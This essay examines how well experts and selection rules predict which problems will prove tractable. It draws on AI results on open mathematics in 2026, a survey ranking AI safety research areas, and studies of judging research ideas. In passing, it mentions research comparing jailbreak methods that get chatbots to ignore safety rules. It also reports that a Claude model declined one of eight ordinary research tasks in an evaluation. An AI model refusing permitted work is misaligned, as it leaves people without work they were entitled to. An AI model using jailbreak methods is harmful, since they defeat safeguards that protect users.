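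The story comes from Constance Reid's biography *Hilbert* (1970), which relies on the memory of Carl Ludwig Siegel, a number theorist who heard the lecture. Accounts differ on whether Hilbert gave it in 1919 or 1920. By 1970 mathematicians had known for forty years that he was wrong about 2^√2, so Siegel may have sharpened that part without meaning to. Nobody could have adjusted the order of the other two problems to fit the outcome, because both were still open in 1970. In another well-known story, Hilbert says that if he woke after a thousand years' sleep, he would first ask whether anyone had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This suggests that he didn't expect to see the proof himself.

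In Reid's version, Hilbert's reasons were that there had been a lot of recent progress on the Riemann hypothesis, while Fermat's theorem seemed to need entirely new methods. He was right about Fermat, but a century later the progress on Riemann had not led to a proof. Mathematicians found the idea needed for 2^√2 within ten years.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the company's internal Claude models, according to djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026). The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The Mathlib Initiative and the organisation that develops Lean endorsed it the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Alpöge steered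 the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

Alpöge did not release a readable version of the proof. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that his attempt to produce one ran to more than 250,000 pages. Until someone extracts the main argument, it will be hard to judge whether the proof needed a deep new idea or a very long series of steps using familiar ones.

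### Expectations in 2024 and 2025

In November 2024 Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a benchmark of hundreds of original problems written by experts (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, *FrontierMath*, 2024). The problems had known answers, and the best models got about 2% of them right. Fields medalists Terence Tao and Timothy Gowers commented on a sample of the problems. Tao expected them to remain too hard for AI for at least several years, and Gowers thought that getting even one right was well beyond the systems of the time.

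OpenAI's o3 reached about 25% the next month, and the record was about 41% by the end of 2025. These scores don't prove Gowers and Tao wrong, because they were presumably talking about the harder problems. Models were already solving a few of the problems, so Gowers cannot have meant the whole set. But according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, by the end of 2025 AI was also solving extremely hard problems designed for top human experts, so the wait for some of the hard problems was closer to one year than to the predicted "several years".

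Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, put money on a similar judgment. In March 2025 he bet Tamay Besiroglu, one of FrontierMath's creators, that by 2030 AI would not be able to write papers as good as the best few of 2025, without human help and at a cost comparable to that of human experts. Litt offered odds of 3:1, which means he would lose three units if AI succeeded and win one if it did not. He would break even if AI had a 25% chance:

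0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0

In February 2026, with almost four years left in the bet, Litt wrote in the essay *Mathematics in the Library of Babel* that he expected to lose. His original odds may still have been reasonable, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster who starts at 25% can later rise above 50% up to half the time. The outcome also depends on Litt's own view of which papers are good enough.

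Litt told Nature that AI's results so far were fairly unimpressive, but that sceptics were wrong about its potential. He was puzzled that the systems were not already making big discoveries, given their superhuman knowledge of existing mathematics and their strong reasoning.

### Rating problems that nobody had solved

Epoch AI's next benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, contains only problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. It began with 14 in early 2026 and grew to 50 in July. Each has a rating for the significance of a solution, on a scale that Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* defines as follows:

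| Tier | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | At least ten years old and attempted by two independent teams, but not a priority for any large research programme | A network that improves a bound in Ramsey theory, the study of unavoidable patterns |
| Solid result | A strong researcher would be happy with it as a typical piece of work | A family of surfaces with arbitrarily many singular points |
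| Major advance | The typical person in a broad area, such as number theory, would take note | A polynomial with the symmetries of the group M₂₃ |
| Breakthrough | The typical mathematician in any area would want to know | A method for deciding whether a knot has unknotting number 1 |

A problem can be significant without being hard, so contributors also rated difficulty. They estimated how many mathematicians had seriously attempted each problem, with answers from 2–4 to 50–100. They also guessed how long the best-suited mathematician would need, working full time, to have a 50% chance of solving it, with answers from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years. The second question comes close to measuring tractability for people, but contributors generally warned that their guesses might be no better than noise. Epoch AI thinks a range this wide still contains a little information.

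Epoch AI accepts a problem only if a computer program can check the solution. For example, the M₂₃ problem asks for a polynomial of degree 23 whose roots have a particular set of about ten million symmetries. A program can check a proposed polynomial quickly, but no known technique, including large searches, could find one. Requiring a checkable solution excludes most of mathematics, because a program can check one object much more easily than a general claim about infinitely many. Epoch AI estimates that in 10 to 40% of the problems, the object sought does not exist or is too large to check, so a problem may stay open even if experts did not underrate its difficulty.

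The first models that Epoch AI tried, in early 2026, showed little promise. Sometimes they recognised a problem as unsolved and simply gave up. The benchmark's change log, kept by Epoch AI, includes these later events:

| Problem | Rating | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One of the early problems | At least moderately interesting | Removed in March, because a solution would not merit a paper of its own; AI had produced one |
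| A Ramsey-style problem on hypergraphs | At least moderately interesting | Removed in July, as too minor in hindsight |
| Unknotting number 1 | Breakthrough | Removed in July, because the program could not reliably recognise a correct answer |
| M₂₃ | Major advance | Solved in August by Huang and colleagues, working with AI |
| Hadamard matrix of order 668 | At least moderately interesting | Solved in August by three people and Claude |

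The last of these is a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. A computer can confirm a solution by comparing about 223,000 pairs of rows.

The M₂₃ solution is evidence against using the tiers to predict what AI could help solve. The problem was in the second-highest tier and was solved about half a year after models had stopped trying to solve such problems. But a success rate for each tier would be misleading, because Epoch AI removed two problems after experts had come to think less of them, and one of those already had an AI solution. If problems are removed when they turn out to be easier or less important than experts thought, the ratings of the remaining problems look more accurate than the original ratings were.

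The M₂₃ case also shows that it can be hard to decide whether humans or AI solved a problem. One of the mathematicians involved said it would be practically impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and AI contributions. Epoch AI first recorded the solution as human. In September it added a "human + AI" category for problems where AI was instrumental but did not work alone.

### What three mathematicians predicted in July

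Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* also contains forecasts by the three mathematicians who helped choose the problems. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester expected solutions to arrive in batches, as each new model made another class of problem tractable, with long quiet periods between them. Litt expected a burst of mostly easy solutions over months or years, then a lull. Dan Romik of the University of California, Davis predicted that within a year AI would produce at least one dramatic new result, but that any breakthrough proofs would be fairly short and consist mainly of counterexamples or rare objects.

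Romik predicted a dramatic result, and one came within about ten weeks, but not in the form he expected. He had good reason to expect counterexamples. In May an OpenAI model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which proposed a limit on how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In July Alpöge had presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, found with Claude.

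On 6 October OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that it had given to a model. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count 63% as complete solutions and 27% as solutions of special cases. Only 78 of the 372 results, or 21%, were counterexamples. One of the most important proofs was 199 pages long.

The October release fits Bloom's forecast that problems would be solved in batches, since it solved many problems on another of his lists at once. The lull that Litt predicted had not begun by early December, but he had said the first burst could last years.

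### The 68 problems that Bloom thought hardest

The mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed well over a thousand problems, which Bloom has catalogued on a website since 2023. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Bloom hoped modern techniques would solve the obscure ones and leave a core of difficult problems that showed the limits of current knowledge. Many of the first Erdős problems that AI solved were obscure, and their solutions were simple variations on well-known techniques.

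In August 2026 Bloom chose 68 of the 652 problems that were still open. He picked the ones that seemed most difficult and interesting to him, and any solution had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal if a person produced it (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*). He called the choice "a very personal and subjective judgement". Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets (sets of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum), so a single new insight might solve several.

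Five models then tried each problem once, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. They had to write their solutions in Lean. Four of the models solved nothing, and a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two. In further attempts, some with larger budgets, it solved three more:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cheapest solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74: can a nearly two-colourable network need infinitely many colours? | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 |
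| 126: how many primes must divide the sums of pairs from a set? | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 |
| 548: does a network with enough links contain every tree of a given size? | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 1: how small can numbers be if all their subsets have different sums? | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 |
| 571: which growth rates can a limit on a network's links have? | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra also made 172 completed attempts on 56 of the other problems and solved none. All 68 problems had met Bloom's standard, yet Astra solved one for $47, succeeding in all six attempts, while most remained unsolved after repeated attempts costing several hundred dollars each. Bloom's list separated prominent problems from obscure ones, but it could not show which of the prominent ones AI could solve.

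Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even the costs are an imperfect measure of mathematical difficulty, since a model may find the right argument but fail to write it in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the unit distance result as an example. The original proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version needed 1.2 million lines, mainly because one deep theorem was missing from Lean's library.

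Problem 1 shows one way experts can misjudge difficulty. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 can be combined in 16 ways (including taking none), each giving a different total. The numbers 3, 5, 6 and 7 have the same property, but the largest is only 7. In 1931, Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best known examples had brought the fraction down to about 0.22. Astra showed that it can be as small as anyone likes, which disproves the conjecture.

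Erdős and two colleagues were also wrong about problem 74. They suspected that a network could be arbitrarily close to two-colourable and still need infinitely many colours, but Astra proved that three colours always suffice if the network is close enough. If mathematicians spend decades trying to prove a false statement, their failures make the problem look harder than it is. An AI system that can easily try both to prove and to disprove a statement may be less affected by this mistake.

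By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved. OpenAI's October release accounted for many of them. In August, Bloom had estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre. The other 51 problems on the list remained open, so most of it did prove resistant for at least two months.

Nobody has rated the other 584 open problems as carefully, so the solved share of Bloom's list, 25%, does not show whether his choices were harder for AI than the rest. The companies that solved them also had more reason to attempt famous problems than obscure ones. Their choice of targets, like DeepMind's decision to work on Go, affects the order in which problems are solved.

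### The most famous problems

The most surprising result in the October release was a partial version of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of a function, the inputs at which it equals zero. All the zeros lie in a vertical strip of width 1, except some that are easily described, and Riemann proposed that those in the strip all lie on its centre line. Until October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a narrowing sliver at each edge. OpenAI's model ruled them out in the outer eighth on each side, a quarter of the strip in total.

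As a result, the number of primes below x differs from its predicted value by at most roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10¹⁶, that allows an error of about 10¹⁴. The full Riemann hypothesis would reduce this to roughly the square root of x, or 10⁸.

The number theorist Frank Calegari, whom Leech and colleagues quote, called it a strong intermediate result that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting" the full hypothesis. Tim Santens, a mathematician who responded in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had thought of it as "complete science fiction". Both spoke after the event, but their surprise is credible for the same reason the Go experts' surprise is. Alpöge announced the full proof 45 days later.

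Another paper in the release settled whether any algorithm can decide if an equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for solutions in whole numbers, but they could not extend that result to fractions because nobody had found a suitable way to define the whole numbers within the fractions. The model's 62-page proof, which depends on two other new results from the same release, does not need such a definition. As with David Levy's doubts about Go, experts had identified a real difficulty, but it applied to only one approach.

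djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. In the six months to early December 2026, AI systems or people resolved 32 of the top 100, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. The average over those 34 years was less than one a year, so the recent pace was more than sixty times faster. Someone extending the old trend would have expected at most one solution in those six months.

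How often papers mention a problem is only an indirect measure of its difficulty. Much-discussed problems come with many partial results for a model to combine, and solving them brings more publicity. But they are also the problems people have put the most effort into without solving, and FrontierMath contributors considered such effort when rating difficulty. If years of failed attempts reliably showed that a problem would resist AI, AI should have solved far fewer than a third of the 100 most-mentioned problems in half a year.

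djbinder also found no sign that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, they made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. OpenAI's figure of 21% is almost the same. Romik's expectation was a fair description of AI's best-known successes up to July, but those were a small, selected group.

### An assumption about what was impossible

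Many computer scientists also relied in their work on a judgment of intractability called the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with n yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. The task is to decide whether any set of answers meets all the conditions. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps. Decades of research had reduced this to roughly 1.3ⁿ, so for 100 variables, about 10³⁰ steps became a few hundred billion. But each extra variable still multiplied the work by a fixed factor. The hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT has such a factor, greater than 1.

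In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that the refutation came with a machine-checked Lean proof and that researchers posted simpler versions within days. Anthropic published its own version in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), whose core algorithm an internal Claude model had found without human input. The exponent in the algorithm's running time grows more slowly than the number of variables, so on large enough 3-SAT puzzles it beats every algorithm whose exponent grows in proportion to that number. It may not be faster on puzzles of the size people solve in practice.

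Many papers had shown that if the hypothesis was true, some other problem must be hard. Their reasoning is still valid, but it no longer gives any reason to think those problems are hard. Researchers stated the hypothesis as an assumption, so using it did not necessarily mean they expected it to be true. But assuming that faster algorithms do not exist gives people a reason to stop looking for them, and the resulting lack of progress can then seem to confirm the assumption. Simpler proofs appeared quickly, which suggests that people could have found at least part of the solution themselves.

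### Whether anyone could have predicted the successes

Litt wrote in his July commentary that AI's capabilities are much easier to understand in retrospect. The record mostly supports him on individual problems. Bloom's standard did not distinguish the $47 problem from those that every attempt failed to solve, and specialists thought that a partial Riemann hypothesis could not be proved without proving the full one.

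Broad categories were more useful, at least until the middle of 2026. AI solved Olympiad problems, which have known answers, before it solved many open research questions, and it solved obscure Erdős problems before most of the prominent ones. Adamczewski and Bloom also describe First Proof, a project that uses problems for which the contributors already have short, unpublished proofs. In its second round, AI systems produced at least one passing solution for each of seven problems out of ten. Astra's 3% on Bloom's list is far lower, partly because of the Lean requirement and the different systems, but problems that one mathematician had already solved were probably also easier for AI than problems that many had failed to solve.

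This ordering did not hold for the hardest problems. The Riemann hypothesis was solved three weeks after Epoch AI still counted three-quarters of Bloom's list as unsolved. Few number theorists would have predicted that order. Anthropic and OpenAI may have spent far more on the Riemann hypothesis than anyone spent on a typical Erdős problem, so it may not have needed less work.

Letting a model try a problem seems a better test of tractability than asking an expert to rate it, though Astra's successes were more informative than its failures. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in its first run and in every later attempt. Of the 63 problems it had not solved by the start of September, someone had solved 12 by the end of October.

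## Rules for choosing tractable problems and how well they predict success

Researchers and funders often have to choose a problem before they have the resources to try solving it, so they can rarely have five AI models attempt it first, as Bloom did with the Erdős problems. Some have written rules for choosing instead.

### Five rules

People in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money, compare problems by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. In the version that the careers charity 80,000 Hours uses, each factor is a ratio:

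Good done per extra dollar = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar)

The three ratios are importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. Suppose solving a problem completely would save 10,000 lives, doubling the money spent on it would solve 10% of it, and current spending is $10 million. Another $1 million is a 10% increase, which solves about 1% of the problem and saves 100 lives. If current spending were $100 million, the same $1 million would be a 1% increase and save only 10 lives.

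Tractability is hard to estimate. In 2014 the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested a way to do it for problems of unknown difficulty. Suppose we know only that a solution will cost between $1 million and $1 billion, with an equal chance for each tenfold step. If $10 million has been spent without success, two steps remain. Doubling the spending covers 0.3 of a step, so it has a 0.3/2 = 15% chance of solving the problem. If the upper limit is $1 trillion, the chance falls to 6%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on a guess about how hard the problem could be.

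George Heilmeier, who ran the US defence research agency DARPA in the mid-1970s, expected anyone proposing a project to answer these questions:

- What are you trying to do, in words without jargon?
- How do people do it today, and what are the limits of current practice?
- What is new in your approach, and why do you think it will succeed?
- Who cares, and what difference will success make?
- What are the risks?
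- How much will it cost?
- How long will it take?
- What are the mid-term and final exams to check for success?

The answers help an official compare proposals but don't add up to a score. A failed mid-term exam gives the official grounds for stopping a project halfway. Because the questions are about a proposal, the same problem can look promising or hopeless depending on the team's approach.

Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, argued in his 1986 talk *You and Your Research* that a problem is important only if someone has a reasonable way to attack it. Time travel, teleportation and antigravity would have enormous consequences, but he did not consider them important problems because nobody knew how to begin. A problem either passes this test or fails it, and the result can change suddenly when someone finds an approach. He said great scientists keep ten or twenty big problems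 in mind and drop everything else when they see a way to attack one.

Hassabis looks for three features in a problem for AI: a vast number of possible solutions, a clear objective, and either plenty of data or an accurate, efficient simulator. David Levy had seen the number of possible moves in Go as a reason to expect a long wait, but Hassabis counts a huge number of possibilities in a problem's favour, because learned judgment then has the greatest advantage over exhaustive search. His criteria show whether a problem suits DeepMind's methods, but not when it will be solved.

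The AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, made the broadest claim: people can train AI to do a task about as easily as they can check the results. A sudoku takes a while to solve but moments to check, whereas anyone can invent a diet in a sentence and then need years to find out whether it works. Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to train on:

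- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the check at once.
- The result of the check closely matches the solution's real quality.
- Solutions can be ranked, rather than only passed or failed.

People can improve some of these properties before anyone solves the problem, for example by writing an answer key or a thorough set of software tests. Wei expects that within a few years AI will solve any solvable problem that has all five properties. The word "solvable" makes this prediction hard to refute, since a problem that stays open might have no solution. His main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, nearly all of which were easy to check. But he also points out that a benchmark without the first four properties would be unlikely to become popular, so his evidence includes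 few hard-to-check tasks for comparison.

### Ratings of AI safety research

AI safety researchers have used versions of the first rule to set priorities. In *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* (2022), Dan Hendrycks, who had led the work on the MATH benchmark, and Thomas Woodside gave research areas such as adversarial robustness and honest AI separate ratings for importance, neglectedness and tractability. The ratings were their own judgments and don't show whether other specialists would have agreed.

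The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, later asked a larger group similar questions. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) divided technical work on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate the ones they knew. They recruited mainly researchers who had published in those areas, and 53 people answered.

Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with two statements about each area. The importance statement was that solving the area's main challenges and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable advances. O'Brien and colleagues averaged the ratings for each statement and multiplied the two averages. They did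 not score neglectedness separately, but asking about extra money partly covers it, since $10 million should achieve more in an area that has hardly any funding.

| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| 2 | Testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
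| 3 | Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| 5 | Testing for hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 |
| 65 | Adversarial robustness to small changes | 3.25 | 3.00 | 9.75 |
| 74 | Why very large networks can still generalise | 2.00 | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| 75 | Hidden preferences of training algorithms | 2.67 | 2.33 | 6.22 |
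| 76 | The mathematics of how training reduces errors | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 |

Most of the areas at the top of the list involve tests and monitoring, and theory is at the bottom. The exact order is much less meaningful than this broad pattern, because only three people rated the importance of the top area and four rated its tractability. If one of those three people had rated its importance 3 instead of 5, the area would have dropped to sixth. Another 29 areas, including every one in fairness, privacy, ethics and accountability, had too few ratings to rank.

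Some averages also hide strong disagreement. If people chose among the five answers at random, their ratings would have a variance of about 2. Twelve people rated the tractability of building verifiable and robust AI architectures, and their ratings varied more than random answers would, with a variance of 2.97. They agreed closely about monitoring AI agents, where the variance was 0.44.

The ratings are on an agreement scale, so a 4 does not mean twice as much progress as a 2, whereas doubling tractability in the effective-altruist formula means doubling the progress from the same increase in resources. Multiplying the ratings therefore gives a number with a different meaning from the formula's result. The top area's product is about four and a half times the bottom area's, but the good a dollar does could easily differ by a factor of hundreds between two problems.

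The formula can also give low rankings to problems that are important but hard to make progress on. Access control (limiting who can use a model and how) had an importance of 4.75, higher than all but three areas in the top 15. But its tractability was 2.75, and the product of 13.1 was too low for the top 15. O'Brien and colleagues listed such areas separately and suggested larger programmes lasting two to five years. The security company Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* similarly describes many of the most important priorities as among the hardest to carry out.

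All but one of the 53 respondents rated at least one area 4 or higher on both scales. O'Brien and colleagues call this a strong signal for funders, but it is weak evidence of tractability because people rated areas they knew and often worked in, and they had an interest in attracting money to those areas. The two-year window also runs into 2027, and testing the ratings would require knowing which areas received an extra $10 million.

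### The rules applied to five past problems

Older problems allow a rough test of the rules because their outcomes are known. The table applies each rule to five problems, using the evidence available in the year shown. "Yes" means the rule marked the problem as tractable. An answer is right if it matches what happened by the end of the fifth year after the year shown. Of Heilmeier's questions, the table covers only whether someone could set a convincing final exam, because the others need a particular proposal.

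| Problem | Solved in time? | Importance, tractability, neglectedness | Heilmeier | Hamming | Hassabis | Wei |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go, 2012 | Yes | Estimates split | Yes: right | Yes: right | Yes: right | Yes: right |
| Protein structure, 2016 | Yes, for most single proteins | Estimates split | Yes: right | Yes: right | Yes: right | Yes: right |
| Adversarial robustness, 2014 | No | No clear estimates | Yes: wrong | Yes: wrong | Yes: wrong | Yes: wrong |
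| Folding laundry, 2016 | No | Yes: wrong | Yes: wrong | Yes: wrong | No: right | No: right |
| Research mathematics, 2021 | Yes, many open problems | No: wrong | Yes: right | No: wrong | Mostly: right | Yes: right |

The effective-altruist framework did badly because it relies on an estimate of tractability, and the available estimates were poor. Respondents to Grace's survey expected AI to fold laundry within about five years and prove publishable theorems in fifty. For Go, the estimates available in 2012 ranged from four years to more than ten.

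The main question in applying Hamming's rule is what counted as a reasonable attack. Go programs that used random playouts were gaining about a stone a year, and biologists had just begun to predict contacts within proteins from evolutionary data. Training a classifier on altered pictures was an obvious way to try to make it robust, and it is still the basis of the best defences. For laundry, a robot at Berkeley had folded towels in 2010, though each took more than twenty minutes. Mathematics is the most debatable entry. A few groups were training language models on computer-checked proofs by 2021, but models still failed nearly all the competition problems in the MATH benchmark, and most mathematicians would probably not have called that work an attack on their open problems.

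Hassabis's and Wei's rules both correctly classified folding laundry as intractable, for related reasons. Researchers had no large collection of robot folding data and no simulator that handled cloth well enough to replace it. They had to wait for a physical robot to finish each attempt before they could check it, and they needed a thousand robots to check a thousand attempts at once. Mathematics mostly satisfied both rules. A proof checker shows clearly whether a proof is valid, and people had written a large amount of mathematics, though little of it was in a form that a computer could check.

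By these results, the two rules were right about four of the five problems, compared with two for Hamming's. But calling every problem tractable would have been right about three, and the two rules improve on that only for laundry. The comparison also favours the newer rules. Hassabis described his three features in talks after AlphaFold had succeeded, so Go and protein structure aren't independent tests of them. Wei published his claim in 2025, when only the outcome in mathematics was still open.

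A larger weakness of Hassabis's and Wei's tests is that they are better at identifying problems that a suitable method could eventually solve than at showing whether that method is close. The features they rely on change slowly, if at all. Go had fixed rules, an obvious winner and fast simulated games in 1997, so it would have passed both tests nearly twenty years before AlphaGo. Protein prediction had a reliable score throughout the decade when results on new shapes hardly improved. Hamming's rule does better on timing in these two cases, since Go had no promising attack in 1997 and protein structure acquired one around 2011. Combining the rules doesn't help much. Someone who required both easy checking and a plausible attack would have rejected laundry but also mathematics, and been right in three cases out of five.

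Every rule that gave an answer wrongly rated robustness as tractable, because its objective was clear and researchers could generate as many altered pictures as they wanted. None of the rules distinguishes a problem that needs one good answer from one where a single bad answer counts as failure. Wei's fourth property, that test results should closely match a solution's real quality, comes closest, since a defence can survive the known attacks and still be weak. But few people would have rated robustness lower on this property in 2014, before so many defences had passed their tests and then failed.

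The same history shows a difficulty with Heilmeier's exams. Defensive distillation would have passed in 2015 and failed a year later. A funder who held a mid-term exam on protein prediction in 2010 would have seen almost no progress, and might have cancelled the work shortly before contact prediction succeeded. An exam measures what the current method has achieved, so failing one is a good reason to stop funding the method but a weaker reason to give up on the problem.

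Neglectedness was more useful than the table suggests, because it concerns what extra effort would achieve. Only small, separate teams had worked on Go and protein structure before DeepMind joined, and its involvement probably brought success forward by a few years in both. Research on robustness produced far more papers but progressed slowly. An early, well-funded effort might still have succeeded, since the projects behind those papers were probably small.

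### Choosing between research ideas

Choosing which idea to try on a problem is easier to study than choosing the problem, because someone can test competing ideas and compare the results. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of ideas from conference papers, such as two methods of getting a chatbot to ignore its safety rules. They counted the idea that did better on more of the paper's benchmarks as the better one, so the study measured success rather than agreement with experts.

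Wen and colleagues gave 45 pairs about language models to 25 researchers, five for each topic. The researchers spent about nine minutes on each pair, and their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, about chance. Counting only the most accurate researcher on each topic raised this to 60%, but Wen and colleagues chose those researchers by their scores on the same pairs, so part of the gain is luck.

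The experts agreed with the majority vote 75.1% of the time. Five people tossing coins would agree with their majority 69% of the time, because each person's own answer counts towards it. The experts therefore agreed only slightly more than chance would produce, and the opinions they shared did not help them find the better idea.

Wen and colleagues then trained the language model GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool for finding earlier papers. It was right on 29 of the experts' 45 pairs (64.4%), while the experts were right on 22. The small number of pairs makes this large margin less convincing, since random guesses would get at least 29 right about 4% of the time. The model's score of 77% on the full set of 1,585 pairs is much more convincing. Before training, it had scored about 52%, so the past results evidently contained a pattern that it had not been using. *Teaching Language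 Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes training much smaller models on similar pairs from public leaderboards.

Those pairs came from published papers, so they included only ideas that their inventors had chosen to write up. Wen and colleagues therefore also tested the system on 35 unpublished projects, where it scored 63.6%. Nobody had to predict which ideas would produce no paper at all, though that judgment may be more valuable to a funder.

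The unpublished projects came from *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), which randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea about prompting language models. People had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI system had written the other 24. Each researcher spent about 100 hours carrying out the experiments and wrote a short paper. Reviewers had already scored the proposals, and reviewers from a similar group scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

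| Score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas scored higher on every measure as proposals but lower as finished projects. The final difference was not statistically significant when each idea counted once, but the larger drop in the AI ideas' scores was. Reviewers of proposals often assumed that a method would work and judged how exciting that would be, while reviewers of finished projects could see when it hadn't worked or when the experiments lacked a fair comparison.

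Si and colleagues found mostly weak correlations between the scores reviewers gave ideas before and after the ideas were carried out. For AI ideas, the correlation for excitement was moderately negative. The average scores for human ideas were stable, but that doesn't show that reviewers judged those ideas accurately, because individual scores can change without changing the average. The correlations are weak partly because of noise, since reviewers also disagree about finished work. Still, someone choosing which of these proposals to fund would have learned little from the reviews.

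This study measured success less directly than Wen and colleagues did, because its final scores were expert opinions, though the experts had seen results. It also covered only prompting methods that one person could test within three months, and the AI ideas came from a 2024 model. Researchers changed some experiments as they went. For six AI ideas, they replaced a planned study using human judges with automatic scoring, but leaving those ideas out did not change the conclusions.

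Many AI safety proposals have no benchmark to show which succeeded, so *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used agreement with experts as the measure. An AI model wrote safety research proposals, and experienced researchers scored them individually. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Researchers agreed 53% of the time before discussion, barely above chance for a choice between two proposals. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, counting only scores in which researchers had strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale, which left 92 pairs and an estimated agreement of 77%. Agreement would be lower for a typical choice, because experts were most likely to agree on these pairs. A reader of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had only about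 ten minutes per proposal, so more time might have changed some answers.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' choice on 60% of the pairs, with a margin of error of about ten points. It matched 69% of the 74 pairs where the two proposals addressed different questions. These results imply that it matched only about four of the other 18 pairs, where both proposals addressed the same question. Random guesses would do that badly less than 2% of the time, so the model was probably applying a different standard from the experts. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models put too much weight on how directly a proposal answers its question.

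Two other models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, scored near chance, although Baig and colleagues note that both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. Their scores don't show that they were bad at choosing research, because nobody carried out the 92 pairs of proposals, and either the model or the experts could have been right when they disagreed. Agreement among experts is a poor substitute for an outcome. The experts in Wen and colleagues' study also agreed with each other about three-quarters of the time, but their majority was right only half the time. The two studies measured agreement differently, so their figures can't be compared exactly.

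*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether models could choose successful experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn set eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. A person or a model proposed each experiment, and the same coding agent ran it and reported the results, which separated skill at choosing experiments from programming skill. Each participant had up to 40 hours of computing on one leading AI chip, and the final score used data the participant had not seen.

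Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and compared each model with the best human attempt on each task:

Compute multiplier = chip-hours the expert needed to reach a score / chip-hours the model needed to reach it

If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score and the model took 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, so it was probably more efficient than the best expert, but the size of its lead is uncertain. It declined one of the eight tasks, so its result covers seven.

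By this measure, the leading models' efficiency had doubled every three months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the experts' doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. The three-month figure alone would exaggerate the models' progress, because the speed at which they matched a human expert's result was improving much faster than their final scores.

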